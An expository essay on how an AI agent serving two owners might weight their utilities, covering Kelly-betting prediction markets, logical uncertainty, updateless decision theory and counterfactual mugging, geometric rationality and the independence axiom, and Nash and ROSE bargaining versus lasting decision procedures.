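In some betting markets, money changes hands by the same formula. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study markets in which every trader follows the Kelly rule, betting the fraction of her wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. Suppose a ticket costs m dollars and pays $1 if a statement is true. A trader who gives the statement a probability p above m spends (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on tickets. If p is below m, she bets (m − p)/m of her wealth that the statement is false. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the bets on the two sides match when m is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth.

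If Alice and Bob start with 50 cents each, a ticket on the route costs 60 cents. Alice bets half her money on the route, and Bob bets a third of his against it. If the route exists, Alice wins Bob's stake and has 67 cents to his 33. If it doesn't, she has 25 cents and he has 75. These are the weights in the table above.

The market also has a guarantee that holds even if the traders' beliefs are incoherent. For any series of statements, let a trader's score be the product of the probabilities she gave to the actual results, and let the market's score be the same product calculated from its prices. A trader's final share of the wealth equals her starting share times her score, divided by the market's score. Since no share can exceed 1, the market's score is at least her starting share times her score. If two traders start with equal wealth, the market's score is therefore at least half the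 better forecaster's, however long the series.

This holds even if an adversary chooses the results, so it applies to mathematical statements without any assumption that their truth is random. It is a good reason to let an owner's record affect the agent's probabilities. It is not a reason to let the record affect how much the agent values clinics compared with schools, and doing so causes problems.

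### When the wording changes the weights

In the earlier example, Alice gave 0.7 to the statement that three vans are enough and 0.4 to the statement that a system of equations has a solution, without knowing that the two are equivalent. Suppose Bob gives 0.5 to both, and the owners start with equal weights. If the agent proves that three vans are enough, Alice's weight becomes 0.7/1.2, or 0.58. If it proves that the equations have a solution, her weight becomes 0.4/0.9, or 0.44. If the agent then had to choose between a job for Alice and a job for Bob, each worth the same to the owner who wanted it, it would do Alice's in the first case and Bob's in the second, although it had established the same fact.

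The agent could ask the owners for the probability of every combination of answers. Suppose Alice gives 0.3 to both statements being true and Bob, who knows about the equivalence, gives 0.5. Once the agent has proved both statements, Alice's weight is 0.3/0.8, or 0.375, whichever proof came first. But this is practical only for short lists of statements, and Alice loses weight because she didn't know about the equivalence.

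The agent would be kinder to Alice if it looked for equivalent statements and showed her the proof before she commits to her probabilities. With the first set of beliefs described earlier, she would then give 0.6 to both statements, and her weight would rise to 0.55 under either wording. However, the search takes computing time that the agent could have spent on the route, and no search can find every equivalence.

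### How an advantage in computing becomes control

Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights of 0.50. Alice assigns probability 0.6 to each of ten statements, Bob assigns 0.5, and the agent proves all ten. Each proof multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 1.2, so after ten proofs the ratio is 6.2 to 1 and Alice's weight is 0.86. The agent would now choose a job worth 1 to Alice over a job worth 6 to Bob.

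This example is favourable to Alice, because if her probabilities are accurate, only about six in ten such statements will be true. Each refutation multiplies the ratio by 0.8, so six proofs and four refutations raise her weight only to 0.55. At that rate, she would need about ninety statements to reach 0.86. But if she has a faster computer, she can finish the calculations before she announces her probabilities. Her weight would then reach 0.999 after ten statements if she gave 0.99 to the right answer each time.

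The agent could prevent this by limiting the weights, for example by keeping each owner's weight between 0.25 and 0.75. But an owner whose weight is already at the lower limit loses nothing by being wrong, so he can make reckless predictions in the hope of a lucky gain.

The agent could also make each adjustment smaller. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe fractional Kelly betting, in which traders stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. This is equivalent to moving their probabilities part of the way towards the market price and then betting the full Kelly amount. If Alice and Bob staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, ten proofs would raise Alice's weight to 0.59 instead of 0.86.

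Deferring to the market in this way is often sensible. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of participants. But smaller stakes also slow the market's learning. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who bet a fifth of the Kelly amount on an event with a true probability of 0.5. After 150 rounds, wealth was spread much more evenly than under full Kelly betting, but the price still swung with recent results, whereas under full Kelly betting it closely followed the overall frequency of the event.

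A better safeguard is the one described for the bridge, where the owners' predictions affect only the agent's beliefs and the weights on their utilities stay fixed. The market's guarantee still applies to the agent's forecasts, and a faster computer doesn't give Alice's clinics more weight.

This also has drawbacks. The owners give up a bet they both wanted, and they have more reason to lie about their probabilities. With equal fixed weights, the agent does the clinic job whenever it gives the route a probability of at least one third, so Alice gains by overstating her own probability. If she is wrong, her forecasts will count for less next time, but she may accept that in exchange for a season of clinic visits.

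### Who chooses the questions

Someone can shift the weights by choosing what the agent calculates, even if neither owner calculates better overall. Suppose Alice assigns the right answer a probability of 0.6 on questions about routes and 0.5 on questions about timetables, while Bob assigns it 0.5 on routes and 0.6 on timetables. Ten questions about routes would raise Alice's weight from 0.50 to 0.86, ten about timetables would instead lower it to 0.14, and five of each would leave it at 0.50.

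The choice can also happen by accident. Suppose the agent has ten routes to check, of which five work. Alice gives each route a 0.8 probability of working, and Bob gives each 0.4. Finding a workable timetable proves that a route works, but proving that a route can't work requires ruling out every timetable, which takes much longer. By Monday, the agent has all five proofs and none of the refutations. Each proof has doubled the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's, so her weight is 0.97. If the agent had finished all ten calculations, her weight would be 0.12, because she was far too confident about the routes that don't work.

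The agent can correct for this by asking the owners how likely it is to report a proof, a refutation or no result by Monday, rather than whether a route works. It then adjusts the weights after any of the three reports. These are proper observations because exactly one of them will occur. But the owners now gain weight partly by knowing how fast the agent's computer is and in what order it searches.

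An owner who controls the list of questions can also repeat one in different words. If Alice gives each of ten equivalent statements probability 0.8, Bob gives each 0.4, and nobody notices the equivalence, proving all ten raises Alice's weight to 0.999. A Bayesian who knew the statements were equivalent would be certain of the other nine after the first proof, so proving those would have no further effect on the weights.

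Even owners who don't cheat can want the wrong questions answered, because each expects to gain most from the questions on which they disagree most, whether or not these have anything to do with vans. If Alice and Bob disagree strongly about a distant digit of pi, both will want the agent to calculate it, which will delay its work on the route.

Alice and Bob could agree on a list of questions before either states any probabilities, but the list would omit questions nobody had foreseen. The agent could instead draw questions at random from a large pool. This would make the choice of questions harder to steer, but the agent would waste time on irrelevant calculations. It could also adjust the weights only for questions it needs to answer anyway, though whoever assigns its tasks would still have some influence over which questions those are.

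The agent can avoid all of this by never letting a proof change the weights on the owners' utilities. Alice and Bob's agreement to let the proof change them is another case of spurious unanimity, since they want different jobs and give different odds on the route. But if the agent refuses, each of them loses the rise from 0.50 to 0.58 that they expected, and they might decide to run separate fleets.

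## Deciding whether to honour agreements made before the answer was known

Suppose Alice and Bob sign an agreement about the vans when both think the route is as likely to exist as not. The agent will finish the calculation, then do the clinic job if the route exists and the school job if it doesn't. Alice expects 5 from this and Bob expects 3. The agent finds that there is no route. The clinic job would still be worth 4 to Alice, but the agreement requires the school job, which gives her nothing. She objects that the road distances ruled out the route from the beginning, so she gave up the 4 in exchange for something that was never possible.

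An ordinary agent would decide again using everything it now knows. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its starting beliefs, so it would hold Alice to the agreement. The usual argument for updateless choice involves a coin toss, and people disagree about whether it also applies to mathematics.

### Paying after a lost toss

The argument starts from counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009. In the version that Demski and colleagues use, a predictor who is never wrong tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $10. If it lands tails, she gives you $100, but only if you would have paid her on heads. The coin has landed heads, and she is asking for the $10.

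Paying now costs you $10 and brings you nothing, but before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. If the chance of heads is h, the policy is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT), you take the action you would have wanted to commit to beforehand, so you pay. Under more familiar theories, you refuse, although you would have signed a binding promise to pay before the toss, given the chance.

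### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi and kept the larger stakes of his original puzzle. The digit is 8, so the predictor asks for $100. If it had been odd, she would have paid you $10,000, provided you would have given her the $100 if it was even. Nesov thinks it makes no essential difference that the digit, unlike a coin, could not have come out the other way.

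A commenter on *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* argued that you should pay. Suppose you don't know the digit and have to write a program that will face the predictor for you. The program will learn that the digit is even just from her request for money, so you only have to decide whether it pays. Having it pay amounts to a bet in which you win $10,000 if the digit is odd and lose $100 if it is even. If you would take that bet, you should write the program to pay. And if you should always do what you would have committed to doing, you should also pay when you face her yourself.

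The predictor has a harder job in this version because she must work out what you would do if an even digit were odd, or the reverse. Nesov imagines that she edits your program. If it contains the line "if the digit is odd, pay", she replaces the condition with "true" or "false" and runs the result. A commenter objected that there is no fact about what a program would do if 1 were even. The prediction depends on how the predictor chooses to edit the program, and an agent that knew her method could rewrite its own code to get the prediction it wanted. So for any decision procedure, some predictor would give the agent a reason to change that procedure.

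If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay", because anything follows from a false assumption. The discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) produced a possible repair, in which the predictor accepts whichever statement has the shorter proof. But this may fail if there is a very short proof that the digit is odd, since both statements then follow almost immediately. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an attempt to give impossible theories a "quality" between 0 and 1, the probability that they pass a randomly chosen test of consistency. This attempt also had problems when the predictor had to evaluate a different digit.

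None of this affects Alice and Bob's agreement, because it has a clause for each report the agent might make. The agent can apply the relevant clause without asking what would have happened if arithmetic had been different. Alice's objection may still be a good reason to release her from the agreement, but the terms are clear. The difficulty returns when someone appeals to a hypothetical agreement.

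### Deals that nobody signed

Dai's post gives an example in which one agent cares only about paperclips and another only about staples. A powerful being has calculated the millionth digit of pi. Because the digit is odd, the being has given the paperclip agent control of a universe that can produce either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the digit had been even, the being would have given the staple agent control of a universe that could produce either 10^10 staples or 10^20 paperclips. The staple agent now asks for control, arguing that both agents would have agreed to swap before they knew the digit, since each would have exchanged a 50% chance of 10^10 of the items it values for a 50% chance of 10^20.

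Once the paperclip agent knows the digit, it gains no paperclips by giving up control. But if both agents always reason this way, neither can get the 10^20. Two participants in the discussion argued about this at length, and both eventually admitted they didn't know the answer. Dai also asked how much knowledge the agents should ignore. If they should honour the deal they would have made without knowing the millionth digit, perhaps they should also honour one they would have made without knowing the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

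Several commenters thought the answer depends on how the being chose the question. If it picked the position of the digit at random, the digit works as well as a coin flip, because about half of all positions hold odd digits. The swap was not a fair bet if the being searched for a position that would suit one of the agents. One participant in the 2012 discussion was willing to treat a digit as random after verifying that the reason for choosing it was unrelated to the answer. By this test, if Bob secretly does the calculation and then proposes a deal that he says Alice "would have signed", the van agent should reject it.

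### The couple and the job in California

Scott Garrabrant, who helped develop logical induction, gives an example in which people care about an outcome that didn't happen. Alice and Bob are a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and if these are the only options, they choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. But Bob has an 80 per cent chance of a job in California, which he would like much more than either city and which Alice finds about as good as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob already does very well in most of the possible outcomes, so it seems fair to let Alice have her way in the rest.

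To illustrate how a rule could produce this pattern, suppose that Atlanta is worth 0.7 to Alice and 0.3 to Bob, Boston is worth 0.5 to Alice and 0.6 to Bob, and California is worth 0.5 to Alice and 1 to Bob. The couple choose the plan with the highest product of expected utilities.

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.2100 |
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.3000 |
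| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.4644 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.4600 |

Garrabrant calls agents of this kind geometrically rational. In general, they maximise a geometric average, possibly weighted, of several expected utilities. Multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten doesn't change which plan wins, so this rule avoids the dependence on scale that weighted sums have. It still depends on where each member's zero is, and an agent using it may prefer a coin toss to any definite choice. For the vans, the clinic job gives Bob 0 and the school job gives Alice 0, so the product of their expected utilities is 0 for either job but positive for a toss between them.

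The couple violate independence, the fourth of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but they prefer an 80 per cent chance of California and a 20 per cent chance of Atlanta to the same gamble with Boston in place of Atlanta.

The usual argument for the axiom is that a dealer can exploit anyone who violates it. Suppose the couple start with Boston as their fallback. The dealer charges them a cent to change it to Atlanta, which they prefer while California is still possible. If Bob doesn't get the job, the dealer charges another cent to change Atlanta back to Boston. They end up in Boston, as they would have anyway, but two cents poorer. If Bob does get the job, they go to California and have wasted one cent.

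Garrabrant answers that the couple would refuse the second trade. They chose Atlanta because of how well Bob would do if he got the job, and they still count that possibility after he fails to get it. They would pay to move from Atlanta to Boston only if California had never been an option.

### The dispute over independence

The essay *On The Independence Axiom* states this answer using a theorem Peter Hammond published in 1988. Hammond derived independence from the assumptions that people carry out their plans and that, at each point, they judge their options only by what can still happen. The dealer needs customers who abandon their plans, so the couple can violate independence and still be safe from him if they keep the first assumption and give up only the second. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice.

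The couple could also protect themselves by predicting their own behaviour. If they know that they will want Boston once California is ruled out, they won't pay to change the fallback to Atlanta. But then they keep a plan they like less. Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment on the essay that such people can end up paying for something they could have had for free. Here, the couple might pay a lawyer to bind them to Atlanta.

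Thornley also cited Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice. When Bob hasn't got the job and the couple move to Atlanta, they either act against their present preference or have changed it to fit the plan. Acting against it seems irrational, and changing it means they are no longer defending the preferences they started with. The essay's author replied that a resolute agent's preferences were always about whole plans, so they haven't changed. This is consistent, but it gives someone who cares only about where she will actually live no reason to adopt such preferences.

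Other critics think that the couple don't violate the independence axiom. In their view, "Atlanta after losing the chance of California" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when California was never possible", so the couple may rank the two differently against Boston. The essay objects that if one may redescribe outcomes in this way, no behaviour could ever violate the axiom.

The couple could use a less arbitrary repair. If they can also toss coins to choose between plans, the plan that maximises the product also maximises a weighted sum in which each member's weight is inversely proportional to what they expect from that plan. With the chance of California, the weights are about 0.61 for Alice and 0.39 for Bob. If Bob doesn't get the job, Atlanta scores 0.546 on these weights and Boston 0.539. Without the chance of California, the weights would have been 0.55 and 0.45, and Boston would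 have scored higher, at 0.545 to Atlanta's 0.518. So if the couple calculated the weights once, at the start, and kept them, they would satisfy independence from then on and still move to Atlanta. An agent could do the same by writing the weights to a file.

The essay's other examples are weaker. It defends the choices in Allais's example by saying that people can reasonably take more risk when the rest of a gamble gives them a safety net. A commenter noted that people instead play safe when the shared part of the gamble is a sure prize. Another example is investors who maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth, but a second commenter replied that they may just be maximising the expected logarithm of their wealth, which is consistent with independence. The author answered that the two kinds of investor differ when gains add up instead of multiplying.

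The couple's case also assumes that Bob can't compensate Alice. Garrabrant agrees that if Bob could transfer utility to her at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities and use transfers to settle the difference. The van owners can pay each other, so they have less need for the product rule. The parts of a single person can't compensate each other, and Garrabrant thinks individuals can sensibly handle their own conflicting preferences the way the couple do.

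### If California depends on a theorem

Now suppose Bob will get the job only if a mathematical statement is true, and the couple are 80 per cent confident that it is. A referee then refutes the statement. If a coin toss had decided the matter, Bob could have accepted Atlanta in return for a real chance of California. But California was never possible, and the couple can defend the move to Atlanta only by saying that they couldn't have known that.

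This is a weaker defence, because the right fallback depends on the credence. With the utilities above, the product rule favours Atlanta if the credence is above 9/14 (about 64 per cent) and Boston if it is below. For job offers, the couple could check their 80 per cent against how often similar applications succeed. But a logical inductor that has only just started may assign any probability to a single unproved statement, so whether Bob has to live in Atlanta could depend on an arbitrary early estimate.

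Dai left this question open in his first account of UDT, in 2009. The agent in that account maximises expected utility under mathematical uncertainty, which Dai called a placeholder until someone solved the problem. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had solved it.

### When early beliefs are bad

Demski and colleagues call a limited reasoner's starting beliefs about mathematics "terrible", because the reasoner hasn't yet had time to think. They want an updateless agent to use later information whenever doing so benefits it, and they use two versions of counterfactual mugging to show when it does. In both, the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and the predictor lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the real one.

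In Version A, she pays on tails if you would have paid on heads after seeing the same practice tosses, so you should use those tosses to estimate the chance of heads. After eight heads in a row, the chance of another is 9/10, so you should pay. After ten, it is 11/12, which is above the break-even point of 10/11, so you should refuse. In Version B, she pays on tails with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses you might have seen. Paying after a particular series of tosses then raises your expected winnings by $50 times the probability of that series and costs at most $10 times that probability, so you should pay even after a hundred heads.

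An updateless agent learns from information if the predictor also takes that information into account. More generally, it can ignore the other possibilities if its choice affects neither how likely they are nor what it gets in them. Demski and colleagues would like the same to hold for calculations, but they don't know how to guarantee it. Demski and Martín Soto specified a version of UDT for logical inductors, but Demski and his colleagues say it isn't very good.

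*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes what can go wrong without such a guarantee. Suppose the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If paying was right the first time, it is right every time, so an updateless agent pays forever. If the predictor uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent keeps paying for the sake of a world it has long known to be impossible. Dai replied that repeated payment seemed fine to him, and Demski conceded that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition.

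Demski's other example is an agent that initially gives a 50 per cent chance to ending up in a world of lizards who reward anyone whose policy is to use new information in the ordinary way. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, even after it has seen that it is on Earth. An agent needs a wide range of starting hypotheses to learn, and many of them will be as strange as this one. A commenter objected that the lizards might be cancelled out by other imaginary creatures that prefer the opposite policy. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he still expected such worlds to distort many decisions.

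He considers requiring the agent to take every fact it learns into account eventually, but slowly enough that it still pays in ordinary muggings. Such an agent would at some point stop paying the weekly $100. The drawback is that an agent that expects to start using a fact later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. Demski answers that an agent with a wide range of starting hypotheses might rewrite itself anyway, and theorems about when updateless agents have no motive to do so rest on strong assumptions.

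### Committing too soon

Early commitments can also be dangerous when there are several updateless agents. In the game of Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, and they crash if neither does. If Bob knows that Alice will give way to anyone who has already committed to driving straight, he should commit before he thinks about anything else. Alice can reason the same way, and if both commit, they crash. Similarly, the owners could each send the van agent an irrevocable demand for the whole fleet before looking at the map.

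Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on these decision theories, maintains that updateless agents don't need to avoid information. They can learn anything and then respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but he thinks the problem is choosing the response. If Alice lets her actions depend on what Bob does, she can adapt to him, but he may be able to exploit her. How much she should adapt depends on her starting beliefs, and if Bob's are different, their policies may clash.

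One compromise is for the agent to be updateless about observations but to update on the results of calculations as usual. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking. It still pays when the predictor tosses a real coin, but refuses when she uses a digit of pi that it has calculated. If it foresees such a case, it can sign a contract to pay before doing the calculation.

However, the boundary between observation and calculation isn't sharp. Suppose a safe contains a note about the weather, and you can work out the combination by calculating some digits of pi. Until you do, not knowing the digits feels much like not knowing what the note says. Similarly, Alice might learn whether the route exists from the van agent's calculation or from a driver who has tried it. It would be odd if that difference determined whether she was bound by the agreement.

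### Merging over all possible worlds

Another approach avoids the question of what to do with new information. In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant proposed giving agents no probabilities at all. Each agent instead has a utility function over combined outcomes, and a combined outcome states what happens in every possible world. For the couple, one combined outcome is "California if Bob gets the job, Atlanta if he doesn't". If Alice thinks that one world is more likely than another, she gives more weight to what happens there. Any Pareto-optimal way of merging two such agents then amounts to maximising

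a × (Alice's utility) + b × (Bob's utility)

for some numbers a and b. Nothing changes when an observation arrives, because the merged agent has already chosen what to do in every case. As with Harsanyi's theorem, the result doesn't determine a and b.

The proposal needs a list of possible worlds, which is hard to supply for mathematics. The owners can list two cases for the route and fill in both, but forty statements have far too many combinations to list, and the owners wouldn't know which are consistent. The participant who made the proposal was unsure whether it extends to logic. Reasoning within the usual theories of arithmetic already involves learning which statements are true, and nobody in the discussion could describe an updateless replacement for ordinary logic.

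A member whose utility covers all worlds can also interfere in worlds that don't concern him. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski imagines an agent that gives even odds to two hypotheses about what is valuable. It can fill its world with rainbows, worth 100 if rainbows are what matters, or with puppies, worth 90 if puppies are. If each hypothesis values only what happens in the world where it is true, the agent should find out which is true and act on it, for an average of 95. But if each hypothesis values what happens in both worlds equally, making rainbows in both scores 200 on the rainbow hypothesis and 0 on the puppy hypothesis, for an average of 100. Acting on the truth still averages 95, so the agent makes rainbows even when it knows puppies are what matters.

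Demski suggests that the hypotheses could bargain with one another, instead of each counting in proportion to a fixed probability. A hypothesis that agrees to lose $100 once might then refuse to lose it every week, and one that makes claims on every other world could get less. He sees a possible connection with geometric rationality but hasn't worked out the details. However, the side that pays in a counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return, so it would agree only as part of a larger bargain.

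### Weights chosen in ignorance

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) studies agents who can't communicate but reason so similarly that each can expect the others to decide as it does. He argues that they should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities. He also concludes that they should be updateless about the weights, meaning that they should not reset them when they learn more.

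In his example, a distant machine makes either strawberry or vanilla cake. One agent, here called Alice, values strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other, Bob, does the reverse. Tomorrow they will learn which flavour the machine makes, and each can then send either some cake to themselves or 20 per cent more to the other. Suppose that the flavours are equally likely, that a portion of an agent's preferred flavour is worth 2 to them and a portion of the other is worth 1, and that the machine turns out to make vanilla.

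| Rule | Alice gets | Bob gets | Each expected beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own cake | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Equal weights, fixed on the first day | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| Alice's weight doubled after the news | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

With equal weights, all the cake goes to Bob, and Alice ends up worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. After they learn the news, doubling her weight looks fairer, since each then sends cake to the other and both gain. But beforehand, both would have preferred to fix equal weights and keep them. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit before they learn such facts. But he doubts that the weights would change much in the setting he has in mind, because nobody knows enough about what distant agents face.

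The table would be the same if a digit of pi determined the flavour, as long as both agents considered the two flavours equally likely. But if an early error had given Alice a 90 per cent credence in strawberry at the start, she would have agreed to equal weights for a bad reason.

### Three times to make the agreement

Economists call people's preferences ex ante before they learn the facts and ex post afterwards. The principle that society should respect unanimous preferences has an ex ante and an ex post version (Mongin and Pivato, 2018). An unfinished calculation adds a further choice, because the owners can agree before they have thought about it, after some thought, or once they have the answer.

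For some rules, the timing of a decision makes no difference. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considers rules that choose among the utilities a group can achieve. Suppose a Pareto-optimal rule always gives each member the same expected utility whether the group decides before or after learning which of several situations it is in. Myerson proves that the rule must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with fixed weights. A weaker condition is that deciding early never lowers any member's expected utility. Together with Pareto-optimality and a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, this condition permits only weighted sums and egalitarian rules, which equalise the members' gains.

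The product rule is neither of these, so deciding early must sometimes hurt someone, and in the couple's case it hurts Bob. If they wait to hear about the job before choosing, they will move to Boston if he doesn't get it, and he expects 0.92. If they choose a plan now, he expects 0.86. Alice expects 0.50 from waiting and 0.54 from choosing now. They could therefore agree to use the product rule and still disagree about when to use it.

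The van example shows how much the owners can lose through bad timing. Suppose they use the product rule, can toss a weighted coin to choose between the jobs, and get nothing if they don't agree. The table gives the resulting policies, with every expectation calculated at even odds, the estimate the owners reach after some thought.

| When they agree | Chance of clinics if the route exists | Chance of clinics if not | Alice expects | Bob expects |
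|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any thought, guessing 5 per cent for the route | 100% | 43% | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Before any thought, guessing 95 per cent | 53% | 0% | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| After some thought, at 50 per cent | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| After the calculation | 50% | 50% | 3.5 | 3.0 |

If the owners wait for the answer, they have nothing left to trade, so they toss a fair coin between the jobs whatever it is. Agreeing at even odds raises Alice's expectation from 3.5 to 5 and leaves Bob's unchanged. Agreeing on a wild first guess leaves one of them worse off than waiting. With a guess of 5 per cent, Bob accepts a policy that often sends the vans to the clinics when no route exists, because he expects to do well in the remaining cases. With a guess of 95 per cent, Alice gives up too many of the cases in which the route exists.

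These numbers support making a real agreement after some thought but before anyone knows the answer. If there turns out to be no route, the agent should hold Alice to the agreement, since she accepted that risk in exchange for a better chance of the clinic job. It should be much more reluctant to enforce a deal that the owners never made but would have made if they had known less than they ever did. A commenter on Dai's post suggested a similar limit for AI systems. If the programmers know the first digit of pi but not the millionth, their AI may treat only the millionth as uncertain. An agent that follows this policy will miss some gains, such as the 10^20 paperclips, unless it signs in time.

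It is hard to say how much thought is enough, and an owner who is further along in the calculation may try to hurry or delay the signing. Alice and Bob could set the signing date before either starts work on the map. They could also limit the agreement to one season, so that neither loses the vans every year because of one bad estimate.

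## Choosing between one merged utility function and a lasting procedure

Alice and Bob also have to decide what kind of agent will choose for them from now on. The agent could merge their preferences into one weighted utility function and maximise it. Or it could keep their preferences separate and apply a lasting procedure, such as a vote or an auction, to each new decision.

The case for merging rests on the first step of Critch and Russell's proof, which shows that if the agent can use lotteries, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. If a procedure maximises no such sum, another policy is better for one member and no worse for the other. So members who share beliefs and can bind themselves should become a single maximiser, and need to bargain only over the weights.

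In the van example, at even odds on the route, the owners' undominated policies are these three and lotteries between neighbouring rows:

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always clinics | 7 | 0 |
| Clinics if the route exists, otherwise schools | 5 | 3 |
| Always schools | 0 | 6 |

The middle policy scores highest whenever Bob's weight is between two thirds and five thirds of Alice's, so the owners can merge without settling the exact weights. Under the product rule, waiting for the answer would leave Alice 1.5 worse off and Bob no better off.

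### Flat and curved frontiers

The Pareto frontier is the set of expected utilities that Pareto-optimal policies achieve. Its shape determines how well a merged agent can compromise. Suppose Alice and Bob have one cake to divide, with weight w on Alice's utility and 1 − w on Bob's.

If each owner's utility equals their share of the cake, the frontier is a straight line. When Alice's weight w is 0.51, each slice adds more to the weighted total if it goes to her than if it goes to Bob, so she gets the whole cake. At 0.49 Bob gets it all, and at exactly 0.5 every division gives the same total.

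If each owner's utility is the square root of their share, the frontier curves outwards, and Alice's best share x satisfies

x/(1 − x) = (w/(1 − w))².

A weight of 0.5 now gives her half the cake, 0.51 gives her 52 per cent and 0.6 gives her 69 per cent, so small errors in the weights do little harm.

On a flat frontier, the members can toss a coin. A participant in a discussion of merging AIs suggested that they bargain over the probabilities of different weights, then draw the actual weights at random. They have to draw before they merge, because an agent that maximises expected utility never prefers a lottery to the best of its prizes. A merged agent with equal weights would therefore have no reason to toss the coin, and it would hand Alice's whole share to Bob for the slightest incentive.

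A flat frontier can still suit both members if the amount the agent can supply to each varies. Suppose that in half of all seasons the agent can supply 1.2 cakes to Alice or 1 to Bob, and in the other half it can supply 1 to Alice or 1.2 to Bob. If it always divides its effort equally, each expects 0.55 of a cake per season. If it weights them equally and serves whoever it can supply with more cake that season, each expects 0.6.

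### Bargaining over the weights

Members still need a way to pick a point on the frontier. The best-known method is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the members' gains over what they would get without a deal. The couple choosing between Atlanta and Boston used this rule, with both no-deal utilities set to zero.

The Nash solution gives a larger share to an owner who can threaten the other. If utilities are linear and both owners get nothing when talks fail, it divides the cake equally. But suppose Alice can arrange for a failure to leave Bob worse off by the equivalent of half a cake. If Alice's share is x, Bob's gain from a deal is then his share, 1 − x, plus 0.5. The product of their gains, x(1 − x + 0.5), is highest when x is 0.75, so the threat raises Alice's share from 50 to 75 per cent even though she never carries it out.

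A proposal called the ROSE value is meant to remove this advantage. In games where two players can pay each other, giving one player a button that destroys the other's utility doesn't change either player's ROSE payoff. Each player also gets at least what they would expect if a coin toss decided who got their way. In the cake example, each player gets half, with or without Alice's threat.

A commenter pointed out a drawback of ignoring threats. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he can only give to Alice or throw away, and she values it at $4. Under the Nash solution she pays $2. Under ROSE she pays about a cent, because Bob gives up nothing by handing it over. He then can't recover the cost of the ingredients. The commenter suggested they make the deal before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice has only an even chance of wanting bread, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she wants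 it.

ROSE isn't a finished theory. Some games have several ROSE points, so the players have to bargain again over which to use, and some examples suggest that more elaborate threats may still work. Nash's rule is simpler and gives a unique answer in cases like the cake. The choice between them depends mainly on whether the members can hurt each other if talks fail.

### The case against merging

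Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that merging fails once bargaining is less than ideal. If Alice and Bob toss a coin for the cake, the loser gets nothing from the merged agent and has a strong reason to back out. The two fleet owners who merge on a flat frontier face the same problem each season.

Members can also gain by misreporting their utilities. With both weights at 1 and no route, the clinic job is worth 4 to Alice and the school job is worth 6 to Bob, so the agent should do the school job. If Alice claims that partial service is worth 9, the agent does the clinic job instead. Bob can respond by claiming 12 for the schools. A rule of serving whoever is cheaper to supply has the same weakness, since each owner can lie about the costs. A third party can also exploit this rule. A friend of Alice's could sell the pair ingredients at a discount on condition that Alice eats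 the cake, and the merged agent would then divert Bob's resources to her.

Ngo also objects that nobody can foresee every decision the agent will face. Its two owners, Alice and Bob, might accept equal weights for clinics and schools, then find that the agent's next hundred decisions all favour Alice. Once they have merged their utility functions, nothing in the agent protects Bob's interests separately. A weighted sum of the original utilities doesn't include a concern for fairness, and Bob can't add one afterwards.

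One reply is that Alice and Bob should make a better merger, since any arrangement off the frontier wastes something. Ngo answers with the example of a marriage. If each spouse makes some decisions alone, their choices will sometimes conflict, and both could do better if one of them made every decision while taking the other's wishes into account. But neither would trust the other with that much power, so they accept some waste to let each keep some control.

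### A coalition that bargains over procedures

Ngo therefore proposes that members bargain over how to make decisions. He wants procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning each member does best by following them honestly. Members could each control one type of decision, take turns at random, vote between two options, or let one member choose whom to delegate to.

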